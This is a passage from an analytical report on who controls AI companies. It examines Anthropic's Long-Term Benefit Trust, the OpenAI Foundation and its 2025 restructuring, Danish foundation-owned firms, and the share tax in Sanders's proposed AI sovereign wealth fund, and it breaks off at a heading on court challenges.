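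That criticism is fair. A former central banker can tell whether a board is being candid, but judging whether one odd test result should stop a model's launch takes different training. The trustees could partly make up for this lack of training by hiring advisers, because their agreement with Anthropic lets them ask the company for resources as well as information. Reserving a seat or two for people who have tested dangerous systems themselves would be better.

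Independence is harder to secure than expertise. On 21 January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, as a trustee. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, or nearly $44 million each on average (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Any trustee who might want a job there therefore has a financial reason not to annoy the management. A trust agreement could require trustees to wait, say, two years after leaving the trust before joining the company.

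A body that elects its own members also doesn't need approval from the public it is supposed to protect. Morley and his co-authors compare it with the board of a hospital or another non-profit that earns money from its services. The comparison is reasonable, but a hospital also answers to medical regulators, and AI had no equivalent regulator in 2026.

### Access to information

Trustees can't act as an effective check on the company if they learn about a dangerous model only from the press. Under the agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit to the trust.

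Both exceptions sound ordinary but could cover the most important documents. For example, Anthropic might build a version of Claude for a defence contractor and find in testing that it sometimes ignores instructions. The company could withhold the test results because they contain the customer's data. An agreement could let an outside expert with the right clearance read the results and summarise them for the trustees.

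The trustees also have difficulty knowing what to ask for, because they have other jobs. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on medicines in poor countries, and Stubbs is a working professor. They will rarely hear of a worrying result unless someone tells them. Requiring the company to report every serious test failure to them within a few days would help more than a broad right to ask questions. So would giving staff a private way to contact them.

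Some of this already exists at board level. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to the LessWrong post, the trust appointed both, so two directors chosen by the trust see safety matters directly.

### Enforcement

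The trust agreement lets the company enforce its terms, and also lets groups of stockholders do so if they have held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough. Morley and his colleagues present this as a form of accountability, and it does make the trustees accountable to investors.

The arrangement favours shareholders over everybody else. If trustees put safety too far ahead of profit, shareholders have the money, lawyers and motive to sue them. If trustees never object to anything, shareholders are content, and the people a bad release might injure have no standing to sue unless they own a great deal of stock. Careful trustees would notice that they are more likely to be sued for too much caution than for too little.

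Delaware's rules on public benefit corporations offer another route, which is to sue the directors rather than the trustees. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over a failure to balance profit with public benefit if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, a campaign group would need about 24,100 Anthropic shares to sue. It would probably lose, because the statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and within the range of ordinary sound judgment.

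This problem is easy to fix when the agreement is being drafted. Delaware law lets the agreement choose its enforcers, so it could name someone with no financial interest, such as a willing state attorney general or a non-profit with a budget for lawyers. The company would object that this invites political lawsuits, but the drafter could address that by limiting the enforcer to a few claims, such as that the trustees had left a seat empty or had ignored a warning they were bound to consider.

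### Amendment, and who can overrule the trust

Under the original terms, the trustees could agree changes to the trust with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority, with the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required size grew as the trust's power did. The company's lawyers call this a failsafe. Anthropic explained that the structure was an experiment, and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Investors putting billions of dollars into the company would also have been reluctant to depend on five strangers whom nobody could remove.

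Critics worried most about the failsafe. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that a trust exists to act against the interests of people with enormous sums at stake, and that its drafters could accidentally leave it powerless. Outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had not published the agreement. As late as 22 October 2026, four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The public charter allowed nobody to convert the Class T share without the trust's consent, so any power to override the trustees had to be in the private documents.

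The trust's terms became clearer with the listing. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, but not the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, warned NPR of the same alliance.

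The protection added by the shareholder vote then depends on which shares count toward the majority. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts, the vote adds none. If only ordinary Class A shares count, the founders hold too few to win alone and would need the support of many outside investors. The employees' Class E shares vote only on special matters, and Mowshowitz explains that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If this is one of those matters, the founders and employees might be able to form a majority without any outside investors.

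In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The new terms protect it much better from outsiders, since Amazon, Google or a hostile fund cannot act against it without the founders. But they protect it least from the founders themselves, whom it would most often have to restrain. A single founder can still save the trust by refusing to vote against it. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the character of seven people and needs a rule for what happens when one of them dies or leaves.

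The alliance between founders and employees is plausible because both hold valuable shares. Suppose the trust's directors postpone a launch and the shares fall by a tenth. Each founder, with a holding worth more than $20 billion, would lose over $2 billion on paper, and the average employee would lose more than $4 million. In 2023, OpenAI's main investor and staff with valuable equity helped to force the return of Sam Altman five days after the board had fired him, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen there. He may have been right about the legal documents, but OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman and still could not keep him out.

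The balance will eventually shift, because the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so even someone who won every election would need two years of elections to replace a majority. This old defence against hostile takeovers could also slow down the trustees, unless they keep the power to remove their directors mid-term.

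### Signs that a trust is losing control

A trust that has a majority of the authorised seats can lose a vote by being slow to fill one of them. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's directors a majority. One of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned 38 days later, on 22 May, leaving six directors, of whom the trust had elected three. His seat was still empty on 7 October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote, so Dario Amodei would have decided any question on which the board split three to three. The remedy is a deadline of perhaps 60 days for filling an empty seat, after which the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote.

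Outsiders should also be able to tell which directors the trust elected. Anthropic did not identify them when Liddell joined the board in February. loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have appointed him, while Kingston concluded that the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as one of the trust's directors. Two attentive readers therefore disagreed about who had chosen a majority of the board, a choice that Anthropic presents as its main safeguard.

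Override rules usually change during large transactions, when lawyers are also rewriting other terms. Anyone judging a trust should compare its thresholds before and after each funding round, listing or merger, and ask who gained from any change. In Anthropic's 2026 listing, for example, the power to end the trust moved from a supermajority of investors towards the founders. Since the listing, Nasdaq has also treated Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. This exempts Anthropic from the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

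The lack of any recorded disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management is harder to interpret. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Gadinis told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay its release, and that they felt at the time that they were ahead of their competitors. The episode did not show what would happen if the trustees wanted a delay and the founders did not. Trustees who always agree with the management may have chosen excellent directors, or may have learned to avoid fights they would lose. If the trustees published each year what advice they gave and whether the company took it, outsiders could tell which.

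### Several trusts with different purposes

Anthropic's trust was a gift from the company's founders, and it left the profits with investors. In August 2026 Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposed a socialist version that would go further, placing AI under purpose trusts as an alternative to Sanders's fund. The article supports Sanders's aim of taking ownership from wealthy investors, but argues that a large public stake might not serve the public while the very rich have so much political power. Under its proposal, different trusts could pursue competing ideas of what AI is for.

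Using separate trusts is attractive when people reasonably disagree about aims. One trust might run a company for scientific research, another for schools, and a third for cheap access in poor countries. A change of president might alter the policy of a single federal fund, but it would not alter the purposes of all the trusts at once.

Four trusts with one board seat each can be weaker than one trust with four seats. If management elects three of a company's seven directors, and separate trusts for safety, workers, science and access elect one each, management needs only one more vote for a majority. It can win over the access trust by offering cheaper subscriptions for poor countries, and then release a model that the safety trust opposes.

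Separate companies also have a safety problem. If three similar laboratories each have their own trust and one postpones a model for six months, its customers can move to the other two. The least cautious trust would then set the pace for all three. Having several trusts works well for deciding what AI should be used for, but deciding what nobody should release requires one rule for every company, or an agreement between the trusts to wait for each other.

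### The state as trustee

American law already has a kind of trust whose beneficiary is the whole public. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain natural resources, mainly navigable waters and the land beneath them, on behalf of its people. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan off Chicago, and four years later it repealed the grant. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 1892, because a legislature could not give away a whole harbour that the state held in trust.

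The doctrine binds governments as well as companies. In 1983, in a case brought by an environmental group, the California Supreme Court ruled that the state had to consider the damage Los Angeles was doing to Mono Lake by diverting water, even though the city had held its permits for more than forty years. California lets any member of the public sue to protect such a resource, a much wider group than the company and large shareholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust.

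Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed extending the idea to data in a 2021 article, *The Public Trust in Data*. Firms collect data on people's movements and habits and keep most of the gains, while society bears the loss of privacy and the political harm. Huq would have states and cities hold their residents' personal and location data in trust. A government could license uses of the data that benefited a broad public, and courts could enforce the government's duty as trustee.

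Applied to AI, this would regulate an input such as training data without changing the company's board. For example, a state might hold ten years of hospital records that a laboratory wants to use to train a medical model. The state could charge a fee, forbid attempts to identify patients, require the laboratory to share its safety tests, and withhold new records if the laboratory broke the terms. The state would not need shares in the laboratory and would have no vote on its other models.

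Huq's proposal has serious difficulties. Unlike a lake, data can be copied, and a company that has copied a data set keeps the copy after its licence ends. Private firms already hold most of the personal data that Huq has in mind, and a government that took it over would probably face the same compensation claims as one that nationalised a company. A government that holds records of everybody's movements is also a danger in itself. Huq's preference for cities and states over Washington reduces this risk but does not remove it.

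The state's bargaining power would also depend on what other data the laboratories could use. They have already trained their models on much of the public internet, so none of them would delay a launch to get a licence for data such as bus timetables. Hospital, tax and school records would give the state more bargaining power, because governments control much of that data and laboratories cannot simply collect it from the web.

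## Putting control of the company in a foundation

Anthropic's trustees can support a delay without losing money, because the share their trust holds pays nothing. A foundation that controls a company typically also holds a large block of its ordinary shares, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's. The foundation must keep that wealth or spend it on a stated purpose, so nobody can take it as personal profit.

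The OpenAI Foundation is the main example in AI. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### What a financial stake changes

A foundation that controls an AI company can have a charitable reason to approve a risky launch. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff want to hold back a model for six months, and the delay would cut the company's value by a tenth. Shares in the company made up about $140 billion of the foundation's $167 billion in assets, so it would lose $14 billion on paper, or fourteen years of grants at the rate it promised for 2026. The directors would not lose money themselves, but they would have less to give to Alzheimer's research, which is listed among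 the foundation's causes in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

A foundation with its own money can also be more independent, because it can hire experts and lawyers without asking the company's management. But it has to sell shares before it can use them to pay salaries. OpenAI's non-profit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported, on top of an earlier promise of $25 billion with no set date.

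The $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of what the foundation held. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation; if it did, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. The foundation could cover the whole $25 billion by selling 2 per cent of the company at $1.25 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was asking from investors in late 2026. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), OpenAI had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted at that price. If the foundation had sold shares then, it would have competed with OpenAI for buyers, so the management had a reason to hope it would spend slowly.

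### OpenAI's non-profit before 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity. Most of the work moved there, and the non-profit's own spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The non-profit's board still ran the whole organisation.

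The subsidiary's contracts capped investors' returns. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter on how AI companies try to protect their missions, describes caps of up to one hundred times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, which also kept the rights to any artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined by OpenAI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

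This arrangement resembled a trust more than an ordinary foundation. The non-profit had full control but, according to a 2023 press report, only about 2 per cent of the equity. Its main financial interest was in profits so large that the company might never make them.

### The crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman. No shareholders could outvote the board, but Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

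The pressure came from people the legal documents barely mentioned. About seven hundred employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, the main investor, assured them all of jobs. Employees had been hoping to sell their equity, but investors now began to pull out of the planned purchase and considered marking the shares down to zero. When a sale went through the following February, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million could sell them for about $2.8 million. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

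Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, sums up the episode in Fortune: "The board’s charter said one thing. The capital said another. The capital won." He is broadly right, though money may not be the whole explanation. The board told staff little about its reasons, and many of them may have trusted Altman more than the directors. The board would have had a better chance of prevailing if it had published a reason, chosen a successor the staff respected and had a second supplier of computing.

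### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control and become a charity with a minority holding. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had been reviewing OpenAI's plans since October. Under pressure from her and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, and it completed a different restructuring on 28 October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, compares the versions.

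| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by the non-profit | Full management control | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Non-profit's financial share | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
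| Non-profit's rights over AGI | Yes | No | Only through its safety veto and power over directors |

The foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that commercial success helps the mission, because a more valuable company gives the foundation more to spend.

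Whether the foundation got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion (OpenAI has not published the real figure). If the company paid out $1 trillion in total, the old arrangement would have given the non-profit about $20 billion and the new one $260 billion. If it paid out $5 trillion, the old arrangement would have given about $4 trillion and the new one $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant brought. The foundation therefore gave up part of its claim on very large payouts in return for a larger share of smaller ones. Mowshowitz thought it had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his argument that a fair deal would have left the foundation with more than half the shares.

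The warrant gives the foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which requires growth of almost 17 per cent a year. If the price were just short of the target in the fourteenth year, the foundation would have a strong reason to favour speed. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias decisions about releasing models.

### The foundation's powers and the states' conditions

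OpenAI's foundation holds a special Class N share in the company, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them at any time. (Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote.) Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that vote for directors.

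The strictest conditions concern safety, where the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, have to persuade the directors they elected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

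OpenAI's agreements also have a public enforcer, which Anthropic's trust lacks. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California gets at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The company's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

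Private lawsuits have achieved much less. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued Altman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed the non-profit's purpose. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge said that she would have dismissed the case herself. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken any promise. Outsiders who think the foundation is neglecting its duties will mostly have to persuade an attorney general to act.

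The main weakness is that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. They therefore appoint and supervise themselves. They also owe different duties in each role, and California requires them to take annual training on the difference. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a fair description of the power to appoint directors, at least until the two boards differ, but it goes too far for the safety committee, which has a specific veto and a separate chair.

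Other shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the foundation holding 26 per cent, they would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. If sales and new issues reduced the foundation's stake to 10 per cent, they would need about three-quarters. The foundation would still choose the replacements. Selling shares would thus make the foundation less dependent on OpenAI's profits but its directors slightly easier to remove, and a foundation worried about its independence should probably accept that trade.

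### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

Foundation ownership is rare in the United States but common in northern Europe. In Denmark, foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies for decades, and his results are mostly favourable. In 2004, he and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did about as well as other listed companies on accounting returns and market value relative to assets. In a 2018 study, he and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies.

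These comparisons do not prove that foundation ownership makes companies last, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful and might have survived under any owner. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem in 2013 by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. They examined 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the company, for example because different people sit on the two boards. Companies with more distance performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen attribute this to a separate board judging the company as an outside owner would, instead of defending its own decisions. By that standard, OpenAI's overlapping boards would be a poor design even if profit were the only goal.

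The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk showed in 2025 that such an owner can overrule a board and enforce its decision. It held about 28 per cent of the shares but 77 per cent of the votes. The share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak as a rival took sales of weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted to replace more of the directors than the board would accept. In October the chairman and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Within four weeks shareholders had elected the foundation's candidates, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chairman. His appointment reduced the managerial distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had found valuable.

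Novo Nordisk's foundation did not face a revolt like the one against OpenAI's board in 2023, mainly because the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, which suited staff with shares and outside investors. OpenAI's directors had acted in the name of a mission that might cost both groups money. Novo also earned large profits and did not rely on one investor for the equipment it needed to operate.

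The Danish evidence therefore applies only in part. It suggests that a foundation can be a patient owner, that its special votes can survive a stock-market listing, and that separate boards work better. It is of little use for judging whether a foundation would hold back a profitable product, because a brewer's foundation that gives its dividends to science rarely faces that choice. These companies also did not normally grow on the scale of OpenAI, which was on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027. Carlsberg's foundation loosened its charter in 2007 so that the brewer could issue more shares while the foundation kept most of the votes. OpenAI's Class N share solves the same legal problem, but it does not ensure that investors will keep funding the company.

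### The argument from amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to lose their social commitments over time. If a company's shares trade at $100, a bidder might offer $110 because it plans to drop expensive safety tests. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling. She would give up $20,000 to keep the tests, but if her chance of deciding the outcome is one in a million, refusing is worth only two cents to her. She sells, and so does everyone else in her position. Directors who see this coming drop the tests themselves so that no bidder can profit by doing it. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize the share price.

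Hart and Zingales list foundation-style boards among the remedies, since a foundation need not sell the company. The Harvard chapter responds that the danger in AI companies comes from "superstakeholders" rather than ordinary investors. These are employees and suppliers who own equity and also provide something the company cannot replace. Besides selling their shares or suing, as any shareholder can, a research team can leave together and a computing supplier can stop supplying. Young companies pay these people in shares because they lack the cash, so the structure that keeps investors out of the boardroom creates another group with the same interest in profit and more power to pursue it.

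The chapter suggests tying part of employees' pay to safety. An employee might receive 1,200 shares after three years without a serious accident and 600 after a bad one, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the result. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms would appear long after the three years. A company could instead pay its staff in cash and borrow, either through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social commitments or through low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. Few investors would lend tens of billions of dollars on those terms.

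OpenAI's crisis fits this account well, although the chapter's explanation of those days is described there as partly speculation. The restructuring fits it only partly. As the theory predicts, the need for capital removed the profit caps and the reserved rights over AGI. But the drift slowed because two attorneys general, outsiders with no shares in the company, had the legal power to refuse. They stopped the non-profit from losing control and gave its safety committee a contractual veto.

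Danish foundations have kept control through listings, takeovers and changes of management, which is evidence that drift is not inevitable. But they have rarely had to ask staff to accept a large loss for the public's sake, so their record doesn't test the chapter's claim. Staff pressure can also work against management. In October 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to describe one such retreat by Greg Brockman. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has weakened too. In the 2025 deal it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing (Fortune, 2025), though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its services.

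### Signs of drift

A stock-market listing will test OpenAI's structure again. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026) and expects to list in 2027. Outsiders can see several signs of drift, some of which had appeared by December 2026.

| Sign | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|
| The same people sit on both boards | Seven of eight foundation directors did so in October 2025 |
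| The foundation recruits from the company it oversees | A co-founder of OpenAI leads its grants on AI risks, and a former vice-president leads its work with civil society |
| The foundation has no independent head | It was still looking for an executive director in March 2026 |
| New directors bring financial rather than safety expertise | Two bank chief executives joined the boards in July 2026, but a safety researcher joined the foundation's in September |
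| The company changes how it measures success | In December 2026 Brockman told staff that revenue was the most important business metric |

The bankers are David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The safety researcher is Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. His appointment to the safety committee is the best evidence so far that the foundation takes the committee seriously. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. It had also asked for full-time staff and outside consultants, because part-time directors cannot oversee a company with thousands of employees on their own.

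Brockman's memo is more ambiguous evidence of drift from the mission. In it, he replaced weekly users with expected revenue as the company's guiding measure and accepted that OpenAI would sometimes build for paying customers first. He also told staff to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. OpenAI is burning $45 billion a year, so it has to care about revenue. Drift would be clear if it also began using expected revenue to set release dates or the safety committee's budget.

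The most serious signs would be changes to the foundation's legal powers. Its board can give up the Class N share, which would end the foundation's control. The safety committee's authority rests partly on a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed, so outsiders might not notice if that authority were quietly narrowed. OpenAI must notify California before any material change to that authority, but it does not have to notify the public. The attorney general could publish these notices on arrival so that outsiders learn of changes in time.

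## Getting shares into a public wealth fund

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI because its predecessor once controlled the whole company, and two attorneys general stopped it from giving that control away. A public wealth fund starts with no shares. A government can acquire them for the fund through a tax payable in shares, as a gift, in return for public money, or by buying them.

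| Route | Example | Size of stake | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid in shares | Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50 per cent | Existing shareholders |
| Gift | OpenAI's idea, reported in July 2026 | 5 per cent | Existing shareholders, who agree to it |
| Exchange for public money | The US government and Intel, August 2025 | 9.9 per cent | Taxpayers, who get shares for a subsidy |
| Purchase | Singapore's GIC and Anthropic | About 1 per cent | The fund's own citizens |

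### The tax in Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. AI here includes data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a scale the largest models reached in about 2023. The threshold is based on sales, not profit, so the tax would apply even to companies that lose money. It would also apply to companies that few people think of as AI laboratories, including Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

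The full charge applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. If a company has AI sales of $199 million and investors value it at $4 billion, its owners owe nothing. Another $2 million of sales would cost them half the company, or $2 billion, so they would do better to turn customers away. A rate that rose with sales would avoid this.

The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Companies that sell things besides AI would have the same 90 days to split off their AI business. That business could then have no other line of work, no directors or officers in common with a non-AI company, and no joint ventures with one. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T took two years from the settlement of January 1982, and its local networks were already fairly separate. Google would be harder to split, since its AI models now write many of the answers in its search engine.

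The separation rules also forbid anyone engaged in another business from holding an AI company, but the bill does not define "held". On a strict reading, Amazon could not keep its Anthropic shares, because it is also a retailer. The rules for a late split also conflict, since one clause postpones the tax until the split is complete and the next imposes it at the 90-day deadline regardless.

A company might try to avoid the bill by merging into a foreign one, known as an inversion. The bill would still treat the merged company as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. A company with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. These rules would stop a company from avoiding the bill by moving to Dublin only on paper, but they would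 not stop researchers from leaving to start their next laboratory abroad.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it if a Democratic Congress passed it. The bill is still the most detailed design anyone has put forward, so its mechanics are worth examining.

### How many shares make a half

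The bill requires a company to pay the 50 per cent tax in new shares, and the Treasury must hold half of all its shares immediately afterwards. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 more. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, arrives at the same number. If the company issued only 50, the fund would own 50 of 150 shares, or a third. In general, a fund that is to own a fraction f of a company needs f ÷ (1 − f) new shares for every old one.

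| New shares for the fund, per 100 old ones | Fund's share | What an owner of 10 old shares has left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 50 | 33.3 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| 100 (the bill) | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 150 (the basis of the bill's penalty for underpaying) | 60 per cent | 4 per cent |

Nobody surrenders a share, but the owner of 10 shares is exactly as badly off as if the Treasury had taken five of them.

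Fast-growing companies keep issuing shares, which would soon shrink an ordinary 50 per cent holding. The bill therefore taxes later issues too, including shares that employees receive as pay. If the company issues 20 shares to new investors, it must issue 20 more to the fund.

The protection is expensive for the other owners. Suppose the company, now with 200 shares, is worth $1,000 and wants to raise another $100. It has to sell new investors about 22 shares at $4.50 and give the fund 22 as well. The company is then worth $1,100, of which the new investors hold $100. The fund's half has grown from $500 to $550, and the original owners' stake has shrunk from $500 to $450, so every $100 raised costs them $50. OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, and covering that with new shares would have moved $22.5 billion from its other owners to the fund. Companies would have a strong reason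 to borrow instead, because the bill taxes shares but not debt.

The fund would also receive half the shares in each class. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors through a single Class T share, so Anthropic would have to create a second one for the fund. The bill has no rule for what happens if the two holders disagree.

### What the fund could pay

Bernie Sanders's Senate office advertised a yearly payment of just over $1,000 a person, which assumes a fund worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. Reason objects that the tax would probably lower those valuations. If they fell by a fifth, the payment would drop from about $1,030 to about $820.

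Finding the cash is a bigger problem than the valuation. Selling 5% of the shares every year would reduce the fund's votes, and the full text of the bill provides that no payout shall "require the sale" of the shares. The cash would therefore have to come from dividends. Because a fund that owns half of a company gets only half of its dividends, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year. Based on its November 2026 offer price, Anthropic would have to pay $75 billion of this, more than 90% of its annual revenue.

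The fund's managers could still choose to sell shares, and probably would have to. Congress would have to approve the money each year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. The bill therefore allows Congress to pay people $1,000 if the fund can raise the money, but does not guarantee the payment.

Sanders's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Alaskan fund has more than $89 billion and paid every resident $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's fund would make similar payments, but the fund itself would differ from Alaska's.

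| | Alaska Permanent Fund, 2025 | Sanders's fund, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $89 billion | $7 trillion |
| Assets per resident | About $120,000 | About $20,600 |
| Yearly payment per resident | $1,000 | About $1,030 |
| Payment as a share of assets | Under 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Investments | Shares, bonds, property and other assets worldwide | Shares in AI companies |

Alaska also draws about 5 per cent a year, but most of the money goes to schools, roads and other state services, and the legislature pays out what is left as a dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. American families could not rely on a fixed amount from Sanders's cheque either, because Congress would have the same argument every year and would be less friendly to the payment than Alaska's legislature.

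Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Alaska's fund, like Norway's, holds revenue from resources that the government already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The AI companies' shares, by contrast, already have owners, who would certainly sue.

### Whether the courts would allow the tax

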